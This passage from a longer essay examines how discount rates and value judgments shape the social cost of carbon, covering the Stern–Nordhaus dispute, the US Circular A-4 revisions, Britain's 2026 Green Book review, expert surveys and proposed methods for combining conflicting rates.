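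The order followed the usual practice of US agencies, which is to count only domestic effects when they assess regulations. Mintz-Woo argues that carbon is different because most of the harm from any country's emissions falls abroad, and because governments can see and respond to each other's choices. Nearly all countries that have adopted a social cost of carbon use a value higher than domestic damage alone would justify. Mintz-Woo concludes that a country should cooperate when others are already doing so. This argument could persuade even a government that cares only about its own citizens. But it makes the weight given to foreigners depend on how other governments behave, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks a flood in Bangladesh matters as much as a flood in Louisiana.

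DICE measures total welfare by multiplying average utility by population, so future damage counts for more when the future population is larger. A modeler could instead count only the average person's welfare in each period, which adds the population term from Nordhaus's footnote to the Ramsey formula. If population grows by 1 percent a year, this raises r by one percentage point, just as raising δ by one point would. The effect fades as population growth slows, but Mintz-Woo cites a finding by Scovronick and colleagues that the choice between total and average welfare can matter as much as the disagreement over discounting.

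Adding up welfare is itself a moral position, because it allows a large enough gain to some people to outweigh any harm to others. Someone who believes in rights may think that certain harms are wrong whatever the total. Mintz-Woo suggests that such a person could first rule out the impermissible policies and then use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the rest. The sum also usually includes only humans. Even when economists use surveys to price the loss of animals, an animal counts only as much as people would pay to keep it.

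Modelers who inherit a model may not notice these choices. Beck argues that past choices can set ethical norms for later models, because researchers build on earlier work and compare their results with it.

### The argument from the cost of error

Some philosophers think values enter even the factual parts of a model. The classic argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

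1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a moral question.

Rudner argues that we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they asked how sure they needed to be.

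Rudner argues that scientists cannot avoid accepting hypotheses by reporting only probabilities and letting others decide what to accept, because a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to earlier stages of research. In animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, researchers must decide how large a difference in cancer rates counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. The philosopher Ernan McMullin had held that the people who apply the science should weigh such consequences. Douglas replies that they often can't, because scientists make many of these decisions long before a result reaches the public.

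The argument applies well to the damage curve, which Mintz-Woo quotes Nordhaus as calling one of the "placeholders subject to further research". DICE-2023, for example, includes an allowance for damage that existing studies leave out. A modeler who refused to include anything without firm evidence would set the allowance at zero and probably underestimate the damage. A generous allowance could overestimate it. Choosing the allowance therefore requires some view of which mistake would be worse.

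It also applies to the growth forecast in the Ramsey formula. If δ is 1 percent and η is 1.5, lowering expected growth from 2 percent to 1 percent lowers r from 4 to 2.5 percent. In DICE-2023, a drop of that size in a constant r more than doubles the social cost of carbon, before counting the effects of slower growth on emissions and damage.

But the argument doesn't explain what is moral about δ. Rudner is concerned with hypotheses that may turn out false, whereas no evidence could show that future people's welfare counts for 3 percent less each year. For Douglas, values play an indirect role when they determine how much evidence a scientist demands, and a direct role when they are the reason for a choice. Values play a direct role in Stern's choice of δ, which is legitimate because δ is openly a weight on people's welfare. But it would be wrong for a modeler to raise a warming estimate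 out of concern for future generations.

### Claims that mix facts and values

The "mixed claim" that Alexandrova describes in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* fits the discount rate better. It is a hypothesis about causes or statistical relationships in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test this, a psychologist has to choose a measure of well-being, such as pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or good functioning. That choice depends on a view about what is good for people, even if the psychologist just follows the field's usual practice.

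Better evidence doesn't remove this kind of value choice. Even if psychologists knew everything about how commuters feel and function, they would still need to decide which of these facts count as well-being.

The social cost of carbon works in the same way. Much of the statement "One more ton of carbon dioxide causes $185 of damage" describes physical and economic effects, and it sounds like a measurement. But there is no single dollar figure until someone decides how to weigh losses to people living at different times. The Review's 20 percent loss and the statement that a climate policy is optimal also combine empirical claims with value choices.

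The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that social scientists could separate the two parts. He distinguished endorsing an ideal from judging how far something meets it. On this view, an economist could report how much an extra ton reduces welfare as Stern defines it without agreeing with Stern's definition. Alexandrova argues that some mixed claims should remain in science anyway, and she proposes three rules for using them:

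- Find the value judgments in the methods and measures.
- Check whether the claim still holds when people disagree about those values.
- Consult the people concerned.

The second rule separates some claims in the climate dispute from others. In DICE-2023, the social cost of a ton of carbon dioxide is at least $32 at every constant rate from 1 to 5 percent. People who disagree about discounting within that range can therefore agree that the model supports a carbon price of at least $32, but not that it supports $176, which requires a rate of about 2 percent. The $32 still depends on other value choices, and would be much lower for a country that counted only its own losses.

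### Whether conditional advice can be free of values

These arguments challenge the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values shouldn't influence what scientists accept as findings. The ideal has a democratic purpose, since voters and their representatives should choose a society's goals, and experts who build their own goals into their findings take part of that choice from them.

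There is a very strong case that any single carbon price depends on value choices. A modeler who leaves out δ in effect sets it to zero, because the welfare sum must give each year some weight, and equal weights are also a choice. Using the market rate relies on the moral premise discussed earlier.

Defenders of the ideal can accept all this and still say that an analyst doesn't have to endorse any single price, because the analyst can put each value judgment in an if-clause. For example, if δ is 0.1 percent and η is 1, Nordhaus's 2006 model gives a price of $159 per ton of carbon, and if δ starts at 3 percent instead, it gives about $17. Stern and Nordhaus could both accept that sentence, because checking it only requires running the model.

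Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages that serve different goals. Manski quotes a similar idea from Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that economists may study the consequences of value judgments they don't share.

When facts are uncertain, defenders recommend hedging. A scientist who can't justify a precise forecast can give a range, or say only that an outcome is possible. The IPCC's guidance to its authors follows this approach, with options ranging from saying that a process is poorly understood to giving a full probability distribution. Hedging is also the best answer to Rudner. Reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis, but a scientist can weaken a statement until it is about as certain as the fact that coal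 burns. For example, Ye and colleagues found that two published damage curves gave carbon prices of $29 and $599. A scientist can report that result with hardly any risk of error, though it may not help a minister much.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this makes the value-free ideal defensible. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that, for practical reasons, advisers can't avoid value judgments, whatever form their results take. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, finds the traditional version of the ideal very hard to maintain. Matthew Brown, a philosopher who studies values in science, notes that the consensus against the ideal is incomplete.

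Conditional advice is relatively easy to give about the discount rate, because the rate depends on two numbers that anyone with a copy of DICE can change. Nordhaus already presented his three runs this way. He still guided his readers toward one answer, by writing that the Review's conclusions wouldn't survive assumptions "consistent with today's market place". He may be right about which assumptions fit the market and how they would change the conclusions, but a government would still have to decide whether to use them.

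Conditional advice becomes harder to present as the number of conditions grows. If an analyst allows two options for each of seven choices (δ, η, and how to count nature, deaths, the poor, foreign damage and population), the model produces 128 possible carbon prices. No minister will read them all, so somebody has to decide which to show, and that decision is partly a value judgment. Choosing the range of values in a short table can also influence the reader. If the table shows δ from 0 to 3 percent, a reader will probably take 1.5 percent for the moderate view, although many philosophers would call it extreme.

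People can also drop the conditions as they repeat a result. "A 20 percent loss, now and forever" is easier to repeat in a speech than "a 20 percent loss if δ is 0.1 percent and η is 1." An analyst who states the conditions has done nothing wrong if a minister leaves them out, but the public still receives a value judgment that looks like a fact. Given Douglas's point about the authority of scientists, people are likely to treat the number as settled.

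Choices in a model's structure cause the most difficulty. An analyst can vary δ in a minute, but has to build a different model to see what happens if rights limit the welfare sum. The analyst also has to know that there is a choice to report. Someone who inherits a regional model with Negishi weights could list δ and η correctly, run every combination of the two, and never mention that the weights make a rich person's welfare count for more than a poor person's.

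## How governments have set the rate

An analyst can list every condition that a carbon price depends on, but an official deciding whether to build a flood barrier needs one discount rate, preferably the one other departments use. So in both the United States and Britain, a central office sets and publishes the rate, which makes it clear who is responsible for it. These offices are the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, and HM Treasury, the British finance ministry.

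### The American rates of 3, 7 and 2 percent

Federal agencies use OMB's Circular A-4 to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version prescribed two discount rates for goods, 3 percent and 7 percent. According to *Comments for the Record*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, OMB called the 3 percent rate the "social rate of time preference" and described the 7 percent rate as the average pre-tax return on private capital. OMB took the 3 percent from what ten-year government bonds had paid after inflation over about thirty years.

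OMB wanted both rates because a regulation can reduce consumption or investment. If companies raise their prices, customers consume less now, and the rate at which people trade present for future consumption seems the right one. If companies invest less, society loses what the investment would have earned. The table shows what $100 of benefits is worth today under each rate and under the later 2 percent rate.

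| Years until the benefit | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $82 | $74 | $51 |
| 30 | $55 | $41 | $13 |
| 100 | $13.80 | $5.20 | $0.12 |

Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent hardly changes the present value of a rule that prevents injuries next year, but it divides the present value of a rule that prevents climate damage in a century by about 45.

OMB rewrote the circular in 2023. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the April draft set the main rate at 1.7 percent and the final November text set it at 2 percent. Both figures came from repeating the old bond calculation with newer data, an approach that even the American Action Forum, which had other objections, thought defensible. Switching to a different measure of inflation raised the rate from 1.7 to 2 percent, which cut the present value of a dollar a century away by about a quarter.

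The revision also dropped the 7 percent rate. Agencies would instead count lost investment as a cost of the regulation and discount everything at 2 percent, which is roughly what Kelleher favors.

Bond yields had fallen, but OMB chose to use bonds rather than shares, to average over thirty years rather than ten, and to treat savers' behavior as a guide to what the country owes people who aren't born yet. A different choice on any of these could have changed the rate, and no bond data could show that OMB had chosen correctly.

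OMB at least made its decisions in public. *Circular No. A-4* (2023) mentions public comment and peer review, and Cordes, who wrote *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), was one of eight peer reviewers. OMB (2023) also promised in an appendix to update the rate every three years, starting in 2026.

The revision did not last long enough for that update to happen. It applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to most final rules from January 1, 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 text. This also removed the revision's other value choices, including advice on giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person and, as Sabin Center for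 Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* notes, guidance on when agencies could count effects abroad.

EDGI, a group that tracks federal websites, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* experts' objection that the law requires peer review for such guidance. Nearly ten months after the order, nobody had called for a review. A defender could point out that the 2003 text was peer reviewed, but its reviewers saw bond data that ended more than twenty years ago. The passage of the order that EDGI quotes gives no reason for preferring the old rates.

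In March 2026 OMB issued new discount rates, but only for leases and cost-effectiveness studies (OMB 2026). The memo excludes regulatory analysis, so in late 2026 the 2003 rates still apply to American regulations.

### What moved the federal carbon price

The social cost of carbon changed far more than the discount rate did. An interagency working group produced the first government-wide figures under President Obama, and later administrations revised, replaced or withdrew them. The table gives the main estimates for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The estimates use slightly different price levels, so differences of a dollar or two are not meaningful.

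| Administration | Rate | Damage counted | Price per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, last estimate | 3% | World | about $50 |
| First Trump | 3% | United States only | about $7 |
| First Trump | 7% | United States only | about $1 |
| Biden, interim figure of 2021 | 3% | World | $51 |
| Biden, EPA figure of 2023 | 2% | World | $190 |
| Second Trump | none | none | no federal figure |

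The first Trump administration made two changes that lowered the social cost of carbon by about the same factor. Counting only damage inside the United States divided it by seven, and raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent divided it by seven again.

The rise under Biden is harder to take apart, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed the models and the rate together. Fortunately both sets of estimates include a figure at 2.5 percent, which allows a rough separation:

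1. In the older models, lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent raises the price from $51 to $76.
2. Switching to the new models at 2.5 percent raises it from $76 to $120.
3. In the new models, lowering the rate from 2.5 to 2 percent raises it from $120 to $190.

The lower rate therefore multiplied the price by about 2.4, and the new estimates of growth, warming and damage multiplied it by about 1.6. The 1.6 also includes some effect of discounting, because 2.5 percent is only the starting rate in the new models and then varies with economic growth, as in the method of Newell and colleagues.

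Some of this was science. Economists knew more about heat deaths and crop losses in 2023 than in 2010, and any administration could have used that knowledge. Whether to count damage from a flood in Bangladesh was not a scientific question, and both administrations treated it as a decision for the government.

### Leaving the damage out

On his first day back in office, Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its figures. The instructions for agencies came in May 2025 from Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, tells agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their governing statutes plainly require. The steps narrow quickly:

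- If no statute requires an agency to consider emissions, it should remove them from its rules and guidance.
- If a statute does require it, the agency should do the minimum and normally count only domestic effects.
- If courts require the agency to count the tons, it should still not turn them into dollars.
- If an appeals court demands a dollar figure, the agency should ask the Department of Justice whether the government can decline to follow the ruling in other cases.

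Clark expects "few to none" of the agencies' decisions to need a dollar figure. For any that do, the discount rates come from the 2003 circular.

He argues that because dollar figures for climate damage are uncertain, they mislead the public when agencies compare them with compliance costs, which are much better known. His argument has some merit, since the choice of damage curve alone can change the carbon price many times over, and a single number in a regulatory table doesn't show this.

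When an agency leaves an unknown cost out of its dollar total, it wrongly counts that cost as zero. No ordinary discount rate reduces climate damage to zero. Even at 7 percent, and counting only American losses, the first Trump administration got $1 per ton of carbon dioxide. Critics of a 7 percent rate can also rerun the calculation at 3 percent and publish the difference. When an agency omits the damage altogether, critics have to produce their own estimate before they can show what it would have changed.

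Clark's list of uncertainties runs from whether human emissions are changing the climate to "what appropriate discount rates to use". The discount rate is an odd item on the list because it is partly a value judgment. The same administration had also just prescribed rates of 3 and 7 percent for every other regulation with delayed benefits, so it evidently didn't think doubt about the rate made discounting impossible.

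The 2023 circular gave agencies a better way to handle effects they can't price. They should describe the effects, and they could calculate how large the effects would have to be to change the decision. For example, a rule that costs $1 billion and prevents 20 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions breaks even if each ton does $50 of harm. An official can then judge whether a ton does at least that much harm. In DICE-2023, it does at a constant discount rate of 3 percent but not at 5 percent. Clark's memo doesn't forbid this approach where a law requires some analysis, but an agency told to do the minimum has little reason to try it.

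Compliance costs are still counted in dollars. The EPA claims huge savings from repealing environmental regulations, but the law professor Dan Farber disputes this in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026).

### A default that stayed behind

The official discount rate is not always the one people use. The EPA's COBRA program estimates the health benefits of cleaner air and their dollar value. Its default discount rate was 2 percent, following the 2023 circular.

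EDGI found that on September 30, 2025, the EPA edited the program's question-and-answer page to instruct staff to use rates of 3 and 7 percent, and removed a link to the 2023 guidance. The software still had the old rates, so staff had to enter the new ones by hand until the EPA updated it.

For a while, someone who read the web page and someone who only opened the program would therefore get different answers from the same data. Using the 7 percent rate, the person who read the page would report a value 38 percent lower than the other person for a health benefit ten years away. Neither would have made a mistake, and they might not know why their answers differed. A state official with an old copy of the instructions could keep using the Biden administration's rate without ever having heard of it.

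EDGI found the edit by comparing saved copies of the page. It treats the change as a way of weakening climate policy, and it may be right about the effect, but the EPA was following a published presidential order. The problem is that the same number could be set separately in the order, the web page and the software.

### Britain's Green Book

The Treasury's manual for judging public projects is the Green Book. Government departments must follow it for any significant spending. Until 2003 its discount rate came from the return that money could earn in the private sector, as HM Treasury explains in a background paper. That year the Treasury switched to the Ramsey formula and arrived at 3.5 percent, which lasted until October 2026. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published in February, shows the sum:

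3.5 percent = 0.5 (δ) + 1 × 2 (η × g) + 1 (catastrophic risk)

The last term covers disasters that project appraisals normally leave out. It also includes a small premium because most projects bring the largest benefits when people are already well off.

The rate fell to 3 percent for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125, because growth that far ahead is uncertain. The Treasury discounted health at 1.5 percent. It reasoned that an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer, so it left out the growth term and kept the other two terms.

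For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials also had to repeat the calculation without δ. The Treasury credited this test to the Stern Review and described the difference between the two results as the wealth transfer caused by pure time preference. Few official documents anywhere have put a figure on that value choice. A benefit of £100 million in 100 years, for example, was worth £5.1 million on the standard schedule and £7.7 million without δ, so discounting people for being born later accounted for £2.6 million.

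The test's discount rate started at 3 percent, compared with Stern's 1.4 percent, mainly because the Treasury kept its 1 percent allowance for catastrophe. Stern had put the yearly risk of extinction at 0.1 percent.

### The 2026 review

Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review* reports that by 2025 several groups had complained that the rate "unfairly undermines" projects with distant benefits. Ministers asked two economists, Freeman and Groom, to review the rate. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended 3 percent and is unusually frank about where that number comes from.

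| Component | Old value | Range they found plausible | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5% | 0 or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| η | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| g | 2% | 1 to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | none | −1 to 0% | −0.5% |
| Total before project risk | 2.5% | 0 to 3.1% | 1.875% |

The range in the bottom row comes from combining the lowest and highest values above it. It runs from no discounting to just over 3 percent, so the evidence rules out rather little.

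The growth figure has the firmest support. The old 2 percent was Britain's average growth rate from 1949 to 1999, while growth over the past 50 years and official forecasts both suggest about 1.5 percent. For δ, Freeman and Groom admit that good evidence on social preferences is scarce and that some ethical views require zero. They kept 0.5 percent based on the available evidence and expert opinion.

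They raised η partly for consistency. The Green Book already used 1.3 to weigh gains to rich and poor people alive today, but 1 to weigh gains to present and future people. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both. Dietz and colleagues demanded the same consistency of Stern's critics, and it seems right to expect it of a government too.

They then compared their 1.875 percent with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2 percent. They added 1 percent for the risk that projects pay off mainly in good times, having estimated this adjustment at between 0.5 percent, using welfare theory, and 1.9 percent, using financial market data. The addition is the same size as the Treasury's old 1 percent for catastrophe, but its meaning is mostly different.

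Projects that help most in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation, would get a rate of 1.5 percent, because money is worth more to people who have just become poor. Freeman and Groom note that climate economists have long used this argument for cutting emissions.

For standard projects, Freeman and Groom recommend 2.5 percent from year 31 and 2.25 percent from year 76. On that schedule, the £100 million benefit in 100 years is worth £7.8 million today. The old test gave almost exactly the same value with δ set to zero, but Freeman and Groom left δ unchanged. Someone who saw only the higher figure might well think the government had stopped discounting future people's welfare.

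They also want to abolish the zero-δ test. They think the Green Book should give one rate for each combination of risk and delay, since a present value is supposed to express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people could discuss fairness separately. Those figures would show who gains and when, but not how much of a project's rejection was due to δ. The old test showed that with one subtraction, and I doubt many ministers would work it out for themselves.

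Their plan for health works in a similar way. Officials would convert health gains into money, let the price of health rise by about 2 percent a year, and discount at the standard rate. Under the old rules, that gives nearly the same answer as the separate 1.5 percent rate. The judgment that health keeps its value as people get richer would move from the discount rate to a table of prices.

The Treasury announced the cut to 3 percent in September 2026 and updated the Green Book on October 28, the day of the Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised a review every five years. The growth figure was overdue for correction, but ministers had ordered the review after complaints that the rate was too high, and they would probably have been less receptive to a recommendation of 4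 percent.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* sets δ at 0.5 percent, which gives the welfare of people a century from now about 61 percent of the weight of ours. That is hard to reconcile with its introduction, which states that the manual doesn't set objectives or make policy decisions. Stuart Mealing, a health economist, found while sitting on a committee that assesses treatments for rare diseases that discounting determined whether a benefit 20 years away counted for much at all. He writes in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* that outsiders often see discounting as "a dry mathematical constant in a spreadsheet".

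A lower rate raises the present value of distant costs as well as distant benefits, as the government found within days of its announcement. Britain has agreed to pay Mauritius for 99 years under a treaty on the Chagos Islands, and an opposition member of Parliament asked how the new rate affected the cost. UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) records the minister's answer that the payments would still average £101 million a year in today's money, but the rate used to calculate their present value had changed.

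The minister gave no new total. If the payments were £101 million every year, they would add up to £10 billion over the 99 years. Their present value would be about £2.9 billion under the old schedule of discount rates and £3.3 billion under the one Freeman and Groom recommended. That is a rise of 15 percent, though Mauritius would receive the same payments.

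## Ways to report or combine conflicting discount rates

A finance ministry can set its own discount rate, but nobody has the authority to set one for all the economists, voters and countries that disagree about climate policy. Some researchers have therefore looked for procedures that people could accept while still disagreeing about δ, η or r. Millner and Heal, two economists who proposed one such procedure, later reviewed the older ways of choosing a rate in *Choosing the Future* (2021). They concluded that market prices and ethical argument are both open to criticism.

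### Reporting results across a range

The simplest method is to run the calculation at several rates and publish all the results. In an example from a Cato Institute article, climate change will do $100 trillion of damage in 100 years, and a single payment of $10 trillion today would prevent it. The article compares rates of 2 and 3 percent, and the table adds two more.

| r | Value today of the $100 trillion | Worth paying $10 trillion? |
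|---|---|---|
| 1% | $37.0 trillion | Yes |
| 2% | $13.8 trillion | Yes |
| 3% | $5.2 trillion | No |
| 7% | $0.1 trillion | No |

This table shows a minister that the decision depends on the rate, but somebody had to choose which rates to include. An agency that followed American practice and reported only 3 and 7 percent would find that the project fails at both, while one that reported 1 and 2 percent would find that it passes at both. Each could truthfully say that its conclusion held across the range it tested. AI tools can test many more alternatives than a person would run by hand, but somebody still has to set the limits of the range.

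Analysts can avoid choosing a range by reporting the break-even rate, which is 2.3 percent here. The payment is worthwhile only at lower rates. The minister must then judge whether 2.3 percent is too high or too low, which is hard without knowing what that rate implies about future people. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* recommends that analysts and decision-makers state the ethical position behind any rate they use.

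That is good advice, because many pairs of δ and η give the same r. With growth at 1.5 percent, r is 2.3 percent if δ is 0.8 percent and η is 1, but also if δ is 0.05 percent and η is 1.5. The first pair gives the welfare of people a century from now less than half the weight of ours, while the second gives it almost full weight.

Reporting a range works best when the conclusion holds at rates the opposing sides would choose. *The impact of human health co-benefits on evaluations of global climate policy* describes such a test with RICE, a regional version of DICE. Burning less fossil fuel also makes the air cleaner, and people get that benefit much sooner than the benefit of a cooler climate. The researchers found that including air quality justified faster emissions cuts at RICE's usual δ of 1.5 percent. Since a high δ favors early benefits, they checked whether the result depended on it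 by rerunning the model with a δ of 0.1 percent. Including air quality still justified substantially faster cuts. They also told readers that 1.5 percent was near the top of the range highlighted by the IPCC, to keep them from mistaking it for a middle value.

### Asking the experts

A government that needs a single discount rate could ask people who have studied the question. For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting in leading journals. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues then put the same questions to philosophers for *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*. Freeman and Groom, who later reviewed Britain's rate, worked on both surveys.

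| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| People approached | 627 | 46 |
| Responses used | 197 | 29 |
| Responses with numbers | 185 | 15 |
| Median δ | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mean δ | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Median η | 1 | 1.3 |
| Median r | 2% | 2.4% |
| Mean r | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Would accept an r of 2% | 77% | all but one |

The economists' preferred values of r ranged from 0 to 10 percent, and their values of δ from 0 to 8 percent. But about two thirds chose an r between 1 and 3 percent, and 92 percent were comfortable with some value in that range. They agreed much more closely than the more than 2,000 economists Weitzman surveyed in 2001, whose answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent.

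Nesje and colleagues entered each group's median views into an updated version of DICE, using a δ of 0.5 percent and an η of 1 for economists, and a δ of 0.075 percent and an η of 1.25 for philosophers. These medians differ slightly from the table because they include only people who gave both numbers. With either pair, the model produced warming of about 1.4 °C in 2100 and a social cost of slightly more than $200 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2020.

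The Ramsey formula explains why the results were so similar. The philosophers gave future people's welfare more weight, but they also cared more about inequality, which counts against sacrifices for a richer future. These differences cancel at the economists' mean growth forecast of 1.7 percent a year, where both pairs of values give an r of 2.2 percent. If growth stopped, r would be 0.5 percent for the economists and 0.075 percent for the philosophers. When Nesje and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2023, they changed the title to *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

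The figure of 1.4 °C also depends on the rest of the model. Ye and colleagues used mean values from surveys of economists and philosophers, and got peak warming of 3.0 °C for both groups in their modest case. Some of the gap comes from using means instead of medians, and the rest from differences between the two versions of DICE.

A government that wanted to adopt the experts' view would have to decide how to derive it from their answers. The most common δ among the economists was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the mean was 1.1 percent. These values give the welfare of people a century from now 100, 61 and 33 percent of the weight of ours. The economists' view of r also depends on how it is calculated. When Drupp and colleagues put each person's own δ, η and growth forecast into the Ramsey formula, the median result was 3 percent, but the economists' median recommendation was 2 percent.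 Many respondents had lowered their recommendation to account for factors the formula leaves out, such as uncertainty and the growing scarcity of nature. In DICE-2023, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent doubles the social cost of carbon.

### Whether agreement among experts is evidence

When independent scientists agree on the temperature of the ocean, it is probably because they have all measured the same thing, but it is less clear why experts would agree about δ. They may have heard the arguments and noticed mistakes that other people make, such as not realizing that a δ of 3 percent makes someone born in 2160 count for almost nothing. Agreement among people who have thought carefully about a moral question is probably some evidence for the view they share, especially if they started from different views.

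These surveys provide weak evidence of that kind. The philosophers and economists gave significantly different answers on δ, the most purely ethical question, but agreed on r, which also depends on forecasts. Half of the philosophers who answered recommended an r equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate, compared with 27 percent of the economists. That half is only a handful of people, but the result suggests that some of the agreement came from a shared view of bond markets.

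The questions were also easier to answer for people who accept the Ramsey framework. Fourteen of the 29 philosophers gave no numbers, and many of the written comments proposed replacing the welfare sum with rights, duties or rules about sustainability. Someone who thinks present people have no right to flood future people's homes can't easily express this as a δ. If such people were more likely to give no numbers, the medians reflect the views of those who object least to discounting.

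Some respondents doubted that experts should settle the rate. One economist wrote that economists "have very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number", and a philosopher wanted politicians to deliberate about the rate. Drupp and colleagues' selection method was reasonable for finding people who understand discounting, but they acknowledge that it may have underrepresented researchers from developing countries, which are home to many of the people who will suffer most from warming.

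The surveys are good evidence that few specialists would reject an r of 2 percent as a compromise. That can be useful to a government even if it proves nothing about ethics. Groom said in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations* that the agreement would help build consensus for the short-lived revision of Circular A-4, the American guidance then under review.

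### Combining everyone's δ

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, don't think there is a correct δ for experts to find. They call it a "primitive ethical judgement", on which reasonable people can differ as they do about abortion or the death penalty. In their view, an economist who picks one value imposes a personal opinion on everyone else. They propose combining the population's values by a rule:

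1. Find out what share of the population holds each value of δ, and use the shares as weights.
2. Divide the world's consumption among these people in each year so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. People with a high δ get more of the early consumption, and people with a low δ get more of the later consumption.
3. Work out how much the group as a whole values an extra unit of total consumption in each year.
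4. Find the δ that would lead a single person to value it in the same way.

If everyone has the same η, the answer is a weighted average of the individual values:

group δ in year t = Σ δᵢ yᵢ(t) / Σ yᵢ(t), where yᵢ(t) = (wᵢ e^(−δᵢt))^(1/η)

Here wᵢ is the share of people who hold the value δᵢ. The term e^(−δᵢt) shrinks fastest for people with a high δ, so they have less and less influence on how the group values later years. The group's δ therefore falls over time until it reaches the lowest value that anyone holds. Heal and Millner worked through a case in which half the weight goes to Stern's δ of 0.1 percent and half to Nordhaus's later value of 1.5 percent. Their formula gives these results:

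| Years from now | Group δ if η is 1 | Group δ if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 50 | 0.56% | 0.68% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 0.56% |
| 200 | 0.18% | 0.38% |
| 300 | 0.12% | 0.25% |

The arithmetic resembles Weitzman's averaging of present values, which also makes the rate decline, but here the decline comes from moral disagreement rather than uncertainty. When η is 1, the welfare of people a century from now counts 56 percent as much as ours under the combined δ, halfway between 90 percent under Stern's δ and 22 percent under Nordhaus's. Heal and Millner also calculated the social cost of carbon with a version of DICE that the US government had used. For every η from 1 to 3, the combined δ gave a cost between the ones calculated with Stern's δ and Nordhaus's.

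In the long run, the group's δ falls toward the lowest value anyone holds, however few people hold it, so this isn't really a compromise. If only one person in ten agreed with Stern and the rest agreed with Nordhaus, the group's δ would start at 1.36 percent, but with η at 1 it would fall to 0.27 percent after 300 years and keep falling toward 0.1 percent. A small minority with a δ of zero would bring the long-run value to zero. Someone therefore has to decide whose views to count, and people who aren't born yet can't be asked. Heal and Millner weighted Stern and Nordhaus equally for illustration, not because half the world agrees with each.

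Assuming that everyone has the same η also leaves out much of the dispute, because some of Stern's critics, such as Dasgupta, objected mainly to his η. Heal and Millner treat η as easier to estimate from evidence such as tax rates. They say the method could allow for different values, though without such a simple formula.

A deeper problem is that the rule treats moral views as preferences about consumption. It gives Stern a larger share of later consumption because his δ is low, as if he wanted to consume later himself, but his view is that other people's welfare counts equally whenever they are born. Someone who thinks it is wrong to discount people by birth date has no reason to think it becomes half right when half the population disagrees. Countries usually settle the death penalty by voting, and those who lose the vote can accept its authority and still think the result is wrong. Heal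 and Millner's rule is best understood similarly, as a fair procedure for reaching a decision.

### Choosing the policy with the smallest regret

In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) recommend choosing a policy directly and reject any attempt to handle the disagreement by choosing a single rate. They use a rule from decision theory called minimax regret. A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best available policy would have been. Under this rule, a planner calculates each policy's regret at every rate that might be right, then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

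The $10 trillion payment from the Cato article shows how this works. The amounts are present values in trillions of dollars.

| Policy | Cost at 2% | Cost at 3% | Regret at 2% | Regret at 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Accept the damage | 13.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

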